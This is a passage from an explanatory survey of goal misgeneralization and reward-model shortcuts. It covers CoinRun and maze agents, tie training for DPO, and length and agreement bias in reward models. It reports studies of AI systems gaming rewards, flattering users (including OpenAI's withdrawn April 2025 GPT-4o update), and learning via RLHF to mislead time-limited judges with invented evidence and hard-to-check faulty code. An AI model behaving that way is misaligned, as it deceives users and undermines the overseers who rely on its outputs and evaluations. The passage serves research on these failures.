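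More frequent rewards would not fix this by themselves. In the training levels, a small reward for every step toward the coin would also be a reward for every step to the right. Frequent rewards make a task easier to learn, but they can show which goal the designers meant only in levels where reaching the coin and running right earn different rewards. For example, if the coin lies on a ledge halfway along, an agent that runs past it gets 0 points and one that stops for it gets 10.

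Infrequent rewards can make an agent more likely to learn a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that offer more frequent signs of progress. In their maze experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect keys it could never use.

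Shah and colleagues found a similar failure even though rewards came immediately. Their agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When an episode ran for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and didn't do this.

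### Following a partner the wrong way

In the world of colored spheres, the agent has to visit the spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner program sometimes visited the spheres in the right order alongside the agent. The agent learned to follow its partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

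Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it, lost more and more reward, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Nobody had designed this failure, unlike those in CoinRun and the mazes.

The feedback was correct throughout training. The agent was rewarded only for visiting spheres itself, never for following the partner, although a separate part of its training taught it to predict where the partner was. But every partner in training was reliable, so following the partner earned the same reward as visiting the right spheres.

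During the test, the agent could observe the reward it had just received, but negative rewards were only inputs to the network and did not change its weights. The agent could respond to them only if training had taught it that a negative reward means the partner is wrong, and no training episode had required it to learn this. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

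### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows the shortcut can create levels where it fails by moving some coins or adding an unreliable partner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how to find such levels without knowing the shortcut. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the true one.

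Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In practice, training stops a little short of the best possible average. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the shortfall is ε, an agent that pursues only the substitute goal can still come within ε of the best average when distinguishing levels make up at most ε of the mix. With the 0.8% share estimated above for CoinRun, a training run that stops 1% short of the best average could end with an agent that only runs right. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability.

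The alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return the agent gets:

regret(π, L) = max_π′ V(π′, L) − V(π, L)

Here V(π, L) is the expected return of policy π in level L. A second program, the adversary, picks the mix of levels with the highest average regret for the current agent, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. If the agent ignores the coin, levels with a coin off its path have high regret, so the adversary supplies more of them. A level with an unreachable coin has no regret, because no policy could do better. An adversary that chose levels only for their low rewards could waste training on such levels.

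This resembles Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's error, but it needs no group labels. According to the second theorem, an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels, no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were at first.

The guarantee holds only if the designers can generate distinguishing levels and the reward is right in them. Generating such levels is easy in a simulator, but a hospital can't create the patients it would need. The proof also assumes an ideal adversary, though the guarantee weakens only gradually with a worse one. In tests on computer-generated grid worlds, standard training led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but still failed in some cases.

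### Would a capable agent notice?

A sufficiently capable agent might not need special levels. The first time it saw a coin halfway along a level, it could notice that its past rewards fit two goals, getting the coin and running right. It could then take the coin to see whether that was rewarded, or ask somebody. One yes-or-no answer would be enough to decide between the two goals. A model that only learns from existing text can't run this test itself.

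But this assumes that the agent still has both candidate goals, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. It produces one set of weights, and if those weights make the agent run right, "get the coin" may not exist anywhere in the network as an alternative. Shah and colleagues discuss training a collection of models that all fit the data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. A system that acts only when all the models agree may be too cautious to be useful. If it averages their answers instead, the result can depend heavily on how much weight each model was given at the start.

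An agent called ACE continued to learn in CoinRun levels with displaced coins, without receiving any rewards there. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that can ask an expert for help, and measures whether they reach the coin and the share of time steps on which they ask. Knowing when to ask is hard because a displaced coin doesn't make the jumps any less familiar, so an agent that asks only when it is unsure how to move might run past the coin without asking.

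The agent must also be inclined to act on the difference once it has found it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice and her friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. When the pandemic starts, the assistant may learn that she now prefers video calls. If its learned goal is to book restaurants, it will use that knowledge to persuade her to go out.

Asking questions can become the misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

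Experiments can also do damage. In another of the team's simulations, an agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and the fewer trees were left, the more slowly they grew back. Although the agent never stopped learning, it cut down nearly all the trees before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

All of these systems are either imaginary or from 2024 or earlier. Today's language models are far better at working out what a user probably means, so the objection is stronger now. But it still depends on training that rewards a model for checking what the user wants, and rewarding correct final results doesn't necessarily do that.

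### Rewarding only the final answer

Many developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program checks the final answer, so no person has to compare outputs, unlike in preference training. As in CoinRun, the reward comes at the end and doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* using *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. In a typical story, someone leaves a room before another person moves an object, and the question is where the first person thinks the object is. A *second-order* question is about what one person thinks another believes.

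The team first looked for shortcuts in eight data sets and found them in four. They asked a language model to propose simple rules, turned each rule into a short program and tested it on held-out questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right choice.

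One of the four was ExploreToM. For questions about which room something was in, the only or most prominent room in the story was the correct answer 98% of the time. For questions about containers, the last one mentioned was correct 72% of the time. A model could use these two rules to answer 87% of the questions correctly without considering anybody's beliefs.

Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on ExploreToM, using supervised training on the answers alone and reinforcement learning with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the model received one point for the right answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. They then tested the models on another data set, Hi-ToM.

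| Training on ExploreToM | 3 billion parameters: ExploreToM / Hi-ToM | 7 billion parameters: ExploreToM / Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 38.5% | 62.0% / 43.6% |
| Supervised, answers only | 96.4% / 32.5% | 95.8% / 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2% / 31.3% | 94.3% / 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8% / 32.0% | 96.1% / 34.0% |

Every method raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 93% and lowered it on Hi-ToM. Supervised training did about as badly as reinforcement learning, so the problem was not specific to rewards. Hi-ToM has a strong shortcut of its own, which makes it a poor measure of reasoning, but a model that had learned to track beliefs should have improved on it.

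The team also had a language model rate the written reasoning out of 10. After reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, the score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while the score for faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning doesn't invent events, rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Zhong and colleagues consider that rise meaningless, because a model that uses a shortcut can answer in a few words without inventing anything. The fall in consistency would be expected when the reward covers the format of the reasoning but not its content. However, the language model that gave the scores could also be marking down very short explanations.

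To fix the problem, the researchers kept the reward but trained on the four data sets in which their search had found no shortcut. On one of these, OpenToM, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 89.1% and its consistency score from 4.2 to 8.3. Its score on ExploreToM also rose, from 62.0% to 71.0%. The consistency scores of 8.3 and 1.0 come from different stories, so part of the gap may be due to the questions.

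For a better check, the team changed a few words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too. Accuracy on OpenToM fell by 7.9 percentage points for the model trained with reasoning and by 17.1 for the one trained on answers alone. The first model had therefore learned more about which details matter, though it still missed some of the changes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have overlooked other shortcuts.

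They also had the model state, as an intermediate step, whose belief each part of the question was about, and gave it an extra point if it got all of them right. This raised accuracy on OpenToM only from 89.1% to 90.6%, but OpenToM had no known shortcut for the extra reward to counteract. The team did not report the same test on ExploreToM. There, a model using the last-container rule would have had to identify the people correctly to earn the point, but could still have ignored what they believed.

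## Hotel recommendations: correct preferences that still teach irrelevant features

A reward at the end of a CoinRun level doesn't show which goal the designers intended. A preference compares two answers directly, but a model might still learn to use irrelevant features from it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, using only correct preferences. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose between two hotels for a traveler.

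A program computed each hotel's true value from its price, its distance from the traveler's destination, its star rating and the amenities that mattered for the trip. In each pair, it always marked the hotel with the higher value as preferred. Seven other details had no effect on value, though real travelers may care about some of them: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In the training pairs, the program set these details according to the hotel's value, so better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. The correlation with true value was 0.99.

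The model was trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference copy of the model. Afterward, it chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% of pairs without it and 64% of pairs with the correlation reversed. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had learned something about price, distance and rating. But it had also learned to use the irrelevant details, because a model that used only those three features would have scored about the same on all three tests.

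### Why the loss favors an irrelevant feature

Moya and colleagues analyze this with a linear utility model. Each answer has a list of feature values φ, some *causal* (they determine its true value) and some spurious, and the model scores the answer by a weighted sum θ·φ. If Δφ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, the margin on a pair is

m = β(θ − θ_ref)·Δφ

where θ_ref holds the reference's weights and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. DPO then minimizes log(1 + e^(−m)), the same loss as in the Waterbirds example.

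Suppose every label is correct, the model's estimate of value identifies the better hotel in 80% of pairs, and the better hotel has the newer building in 90% of pairs, independently of whether the estimate is right. With unlimited pairs, the loss is lowest when the weight on the value estimate is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the weight on building age is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The model therefore always picks the hotel with the newer building, even when its value estimate favors the other one. It is right 90% of the time in training, but would be right 50% of the time if building age were unrelated to which hotel is better, and 10% of the time if the better hotel had the older building in 90% of pairs.

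The theorem covers any number of features. For small margins, the loss is close to ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8, which is lowest at m = 2. Training then amounts to a linear regression that tries to bring every pair's margin close to 2, and its solution satisfies

Σ(θ − θ_ref) = (2/β)μ

where μ is the average of Δφ and Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Preferred answers may have more of it on average, or its differences may go along with differences in a causal feature. According to the theorem, if either is true, the change in the spurious weights is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only if the effects cancel exactly. Because μ and Σ are averages over the whole training distribution, this is already the result for infinite data.

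The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- Changing only a spurious feature never changes the preference. The hotel data satisfy this by construction.
- The score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. This is exact for linear models, while a language model can also change how it represents the features.
- Margins stay well below 1 in size. This is plausible early in training, when the model is still close to the reference.
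- No feature difference is an exact combination of the others. Otherwise, many sets of weights would fit equally well.

Suppose annotators choose the better answer with a probability that follows the logistic curve the loss assumes, and the model reads every causal feature without error. With infinite data and no limit on the weights, the loss is then lowest at the true weights. These are zero for every spurious feature, however strong the correlation, because spurious features add nothing to what the causal features already predict. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) summarizes its results as suggesting that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. That summary is too broad, since it doesn't hold in this case.

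Moya and colleagues simulated labels of this kind. The spurious weights rose early in training and then drifted down, but ended above the predicted level. In another simulation with such labels, they limited the overall size of the weights, and accuracy stayed just below chance when the correlation was reversed, with up to 50,000 pairs. Such a limit can favor spreading weight over several correlated features. The problem can also arise when the model has an imperfect estimate of true value, as in the example with building age.

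### More preferences of the same kind

A second theorem divides the trained model's shortfall on new data into two parts. The first comes from the finite sample, and its bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The second, which does not depend on n, is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the new one. This theorem also assumes that features and weights are limited in size and that the new data don't vary much more than the training data in any direction.

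The researchers tested this prediction with a small neural network. They gave each item a hidden quality, ten causal features that tracked it and several spurious ones, then mixed all the features through a fixed random network so that the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds. When they tested the trained model with the correlation reversed, its accuracy stayed near 25%, half the 50% expected from guessing, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

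The design partly explains why the result was so bad. Each causal feature was the hidden quality plus noise of about the same size, while one of the spurious features had much less noise. The best predictor for the training distribution would therefore rely heavily on that feature, and more data would only bring the network closer to that predictor. The experiment shows that a large sample can't correct a shortcut that predicts the labels better than the causal features do, but not that preference training always gives so much weight to irrelevant features.

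The analysis also applies to reward models, because they are usually trained with a loss of the same form. Other ways of training language models on examples have similar problems. In 2025, researchers compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single outputs marked as good or bad. The synthetic tasks covered mathematics, following instructions with constraints and answering questions about documents, with spurious correlations at 10% or 90%. Performance often but not always fell at the higher level. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with more complex context.

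### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Developers either pick the preferred answer in each pair by coin flip or include the pair twice, once with each label. The loss function stays the same.

Random labels may look like noise, but they push the model toward indifference. With both labels, the loss on a tie is

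log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)

At m = 0, both terms are ln 2, so the loss is about 1.39. At m = 2 or m = −2, the terms are 0.13 and 2.13, for a total of about 2.25. The slope of the loss, tanh(m/2), is negative below m = 0 and positive above it, so the minimum is at m = 0. At m = 2, the label that agrees with the model pulls the margin up with a strength of 0.12, and the other label pulls it down with a strength of 0.88. Being confidently wrong adds more to the loss than being confidently right removes, so training shrinks the model's confidence.

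In a tie, the causal features are equal, so the whole margin comes from spurious ones. The margin is the sum of each spurious feature's weight times its difference between the two answers. Suppose ties differ in lobby size, street number and something nobody has noticed, such as the length of the hotel's name. If these differences vary independently from one tie to the next, the margin can be zero on every tie only if all three weights are zero. Nobody has to name or measure the features. But if a feature is the same in both answers of every tie, ties don't correct its weight.

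The table shows the building-age example after adding ties, which make up 30% of the data. In each tie, the two hotels have equal value estimates, and their building ages differ either as much as in the ordinary pairs or twice as much.

| Training data | Weight on value estimate | Weight on building age | Accuracy, link kept / removed / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% / 50% / 10% |
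| With ties, same difference in age | 1.13 | 1.08 | 80% / 80% / 80% |
| With ties, twice the difference | 1.21 | 0.48 | 80% / 80% / 80% |

The model loses 10 percentage points on familiar data because building age was useful there. It keeps some weight on building age because the ordinary pairs still favor it.

For the linear model, Moya and colleagues derive a bound on how much weight remains. If spurious differences have variance λ₀ in ordinary pairs and σ² in ties, and a share α of the data is ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most

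αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

of their former size. In the linear simulations, σ² was five times λ₀, so 30% ties would leave at most about 32% of the weight and 10% ties at most about 64%. The simulations closely followed this formula. The proof also requires that adding ties doesn't strengthen the ordinary pairs' pull toward the spurious features.

In the neural-network test, making 25% of the data ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%, but only when the training set was large enough. For the Llama model, the team added 30% ties of one of two types. *Informative* ties paired hotels of nearly equal value with very different irrelevant details. *Uninformative* ties also paired hotels of similar value, but the irrelevant details still correlated with value, so they were similar too.

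| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The tie-trained models received the ties on top of all the ordinary preferences, so they had more data. The extra data can't explain why models trained with informative ties did 10 points better on the reversed test than models trained with the same number of uninformative ties.

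With informative ties, the model surprisingly did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. Under the reversed correlation, the irrelevant details may count against the better hotel roughly in proportion to how much better it is, so the model still chooses that hotel if the details have less total weight than the causal features. Without the correlation, the details vary at random, and a large random difference can outweigh a small difference in value. The 83% therefore suggests that ties reduced the model's use of irrelevant details but did not eliminate it.

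### Choosing which ties to use

If a model already scores both options in a tie equally, its margin is zero and it learns nothing from the tie. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to get more out of a small number of ties. They train a model on ordinary preferences, measure its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary preferences and the selected ties.

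For the linear model, if the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's margin. A tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5. This is an average, and some ties can increase the model's use of spurious features, because the other weights readjust when the tie enters training. The researchers also tested a method that takes more computation and estimates each tie's effect individually. It performed about as well on hotels and worse on the second language task, in which the model had to prefer the safer of two responses.

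The second task used responses from an existing safety data set. The team inserted emojis so that the safer response usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. The table shows test accuracy, with the correlation reversed, for models trained with 500 ties.

| Task | Randomly chosen ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

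For hotel recommendations, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The 92.1% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 87%, because the team changed both how it computed hotel value and how it constructed the ties.

### What tie training requires

Tie training changes the data in a way that weakens the correlation that caused the problem. Conflicting examples, such as pairs in which the better hotel has the older building, also weaken it, and each one corrects the model more strongly than a tie does. But to build such a pair deliberately, a developer has to know which feature to reverse, and too many of these pairs could teach the model to prefer old buildings. Ties, by contrast, stop having an effect once the spurious weight reaches zero.

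The language-model experiments don't test the main advantage of ties, which is that they can correct features nobody has named. In both papers, the researchers knew the irrelevant hotel details and varied them on purpose. A stronger test would build ties without the list of spurious features, then reverse a feature that nobody had targeted.

Somebody also has to recognize when two answers are roughly equally good. In a linear simulation by Moya and colleagues, the spurious weights still shrank sharply when tied answers differed slightly in causal features (a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features). Larger mistakes would do more harm. If annotators call two answers equal when one is more accurate, training on both labels also reduces the weight on accuracy. Choosing ties with large margins could make this worse, because a model that has correctly learned to value accuracy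 will have a large margin on these mislabeled pairs.

Developers could collect ties by letting annotators mark two answers as about equally good. They could also have a language model rewrite an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then ask people to check the rewrites. Forcing annotators to pick a winner between nearly equal answers would be riskier, since they could easily be swayed by length or polish. If annotators' preferences are biased, their judgments of equality may be too, and training on ties can't correct that.

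The language-model evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters and from tasks with artificial correlations. The emoji task is more realistic than the hotel task because its responses come from an existing data set, but the researchers still inserted its shortcut. Neither paper shows that tie training reduces a bias a language model acquired from ordinary human preferences, such as a preference for long answers. Both leave tests on natural preference data to future work, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues add that such tests will need a way to change an answer without changing its quality.

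## Reward models that score length and agreement

The preferences in the hotel example were all correct. Human judges are less consistent, and many slightly prefer answers that are longer or that agree with them. Their feedback rewards these shortcuts directly, so more feedback from the same judges won't help. In the hotel example, irrelevant details lost their weight given unlimited data and a perfect reading of every relevant feature. Under the same conditions, a model trained on these judges' feedback would still learn to favor length.

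### From comparisons to a score

Developers fit a reward model r to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted chance that one response is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%.

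Suppose judges pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the longer answer ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, points higher. Reinforcement learning can then magnify this small difference. It trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behavior. In theory, the best result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on a model that originally wrote long and short answers equally often.

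| β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

At β = 1, the model is only as biased as the judges. A smaller β lets it move further toward high scores, and the bias then appears in nearly every answer. Length also varies by degree, so if the score keeps rising with every extra sentence, the model can write answers longer than any the judges compared.

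### When a learned reward passes its test and fails in use

A reward model can go badly wrong outside its training comparisons even if the judges are unbiased. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. A program compared pairs of robot movements using a known true reward. The team fitted a reward model to 52,326 of these comparisons. They trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

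| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model gave the worse robot a higher average score than the better one, so the worse robots had not simply failed to earn the learned reward. In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both measures shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

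The new comparisons came from the same source as the training ones and contained few movements of this kind. Reinforcement learning then produced many of them because they scored well. Here the reward was wrong, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, greatly improved the robot's performance. Tien and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to performance, and the robot sometimes did worse when accuracy rose.

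### Length and flattery in human comparisons

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied answer length in *A Long Way to Go*, using three public sets of comparisons meant to capture helpfulness. The longer answer won only about 56% to 63% of the comparisons, yet the scores of reward models trained on them correlated strongly with length. When the team trained language models using these scores as the reward, much of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

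They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary training had achieved over the starting model. Another language model scored the answers, so part of that improvement may reflect its bias toward longer answers. Several changes to training reduced the growth in length, but none worked equally well in every setting.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. When a user questioned a correct answer, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

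"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors. The paper also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on common misconceptions, and in 95% of cases it scored an answer that endorsed the user's misconception above a plain correction.

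Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training wasn't its only source. Further training increased some forms but not others. Agreement is also harder to penalize than length, because users are often right. Agreement conflicts with accuracy when the user is wrong, and a judge can recognize those cases only by knowing or checking the facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

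On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

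Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because, like the new reward signal, it mainly measured whether people liked the answers.

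OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow behavior problems to block a launch even when the metrics look good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let interested users test models early. It did not publish measurements of each change's effect, so its account of how much the thumbs-up data contributed rests on its own judgment.

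### Judges with little time

Judges with no preference for length or flattery can still approve wrong answers because they can't check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training affects such mistakes. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem.

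After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs. The models had learned, among other things, to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to check. They learned this without being instructed to mislead anyone, because a convincing wrong answer earned the same approval as a right one.

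The judges in this experiment had access to the passages but too little time to study them, so more time could have improved their feedback. Extra time would be much less useful to a judge who sees only text, like the rater in the green-banana example. Such a judge can check whether an answer contradicts itself or conflicts with common knowledge, but otherwise has to rely on signs of quality such as detail, fluency and confidence, each of which can become a shortcut.

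### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting points for length to correct length bias can shift a model toward another unwanted feature. Reward models often give higher scores to several features that occur together, such as length, confidence and agreement. When a penalty stops one of them from raising the score, training can still raise it through the others.

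The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with an existing reward model. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
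| Accuracy on trivia questions without answer options | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The model's score on a sycophancy test did not change significantly, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

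Confidence may have risen because hedging takes words. At λ = 8, leaving out a ten-token caveat avoids a 0.8-point penalty, and the reward model may raise the score further because the answer sounds surer. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The experiment doesn't establish that the rise in confidence caused the drop in accuracy. Pressure to be brief could have harmed accuracy in another way, such as by cutting out useful reasoning. The result also comes from one small model and one reward model.

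Lamparth and colleagues prove that the usual tests of reward models can't detect this problem reliably. Those tests score a fixed collection of answers, whereas a trained model writes new ones. In the proof, the same corrected reward is applied to four different starting models, with identical results on the fixed test. Training the four models leads to four different outcomes:

- quality improves and no other bias changes
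- quality improves but another bias changes too
- another bias changes and quality doesn't improve
- quality falls without a change in any other bias

To check for a substitution, developers have to compare the answers of a model trained on the original reward with those of a model trained on the corrected one, and measure other features as well as quality. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the fixed test would not reveal a substitution. The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, developers can rule out a substitution only among the features they measure.

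In a re-test of a published correction for length, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers in a standard set. But language models choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the model's original length bias in either direction.

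The team also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none had enough evidence to show a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the team's own re-tests. Twelve others reported better answers after training but didn't measure enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting answers. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that all the methods failed.

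### Methods that report success

Some recent methods try to correct several biases at once. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduced PRISM, which measures a list of suspect features in each answer and penalizes any correlation between them and the reward. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, PRISM raised the score of a Llama-3 model from 84.7% to 87.8%. On another test, RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

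PRISM needs the list in advance, just as inoculation prompting needs a description of the unwanted behavior. Length is easy to count, but the team asked GPT-4o to rate each answer's sycophancy from 0 to 10, so any bias in those ratings enters the correction. The list also included helpfulness, which developers normally want to reward.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred answer in a pair without changing its main content, for example by removing headings or repetition. If the edit greatly changes the reward model's margin between the two answers, or reverses which one scores higher, that pair counts for less in training. The method recalculates these weights as the model learns. Weights fixed before training did worse than no weights, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits were meant to reveal.

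On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are misleading, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each test item is a choice between a better and a worse answer, so guessing would score 50%, and the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance. DynaCF's edits cover four kinds of surface feature, and only in the preferred answer.

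CausalRM, described in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require such a list. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, and only the "causal" part feeds into the score. A second predictor tries to infer the preference from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever information helps the predictor. Training also limits how much information the causal part can carry, which discourages it from keeping irrelevant details.

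A test of CausalRM added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If these additions are independent, the preferred answer has the phrase in about 94% of the pairs where only one answer does. On test data containing the phrase, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data. For CausalRM, the difference was 1.7 points. Language models trained with CausalRM also averaged 74.0% on mathematics problems with known answers, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary reward model.

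The mathematics result is good evidence because the answer key doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But the objective can't directly distinguish a shortcut from real quality if both predict the preferences, because it pushes anything that predicts them out of the non-causal part and can leave it in the causal one. The limit on information may favor quality in some data sets and the shortcut in others. Yang and colleagues' main checks covered only length and the inserted phrase.

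| Method | Shortcuts named for training | Main measurements on language models trained or selected with the reward |
|---|---|---|
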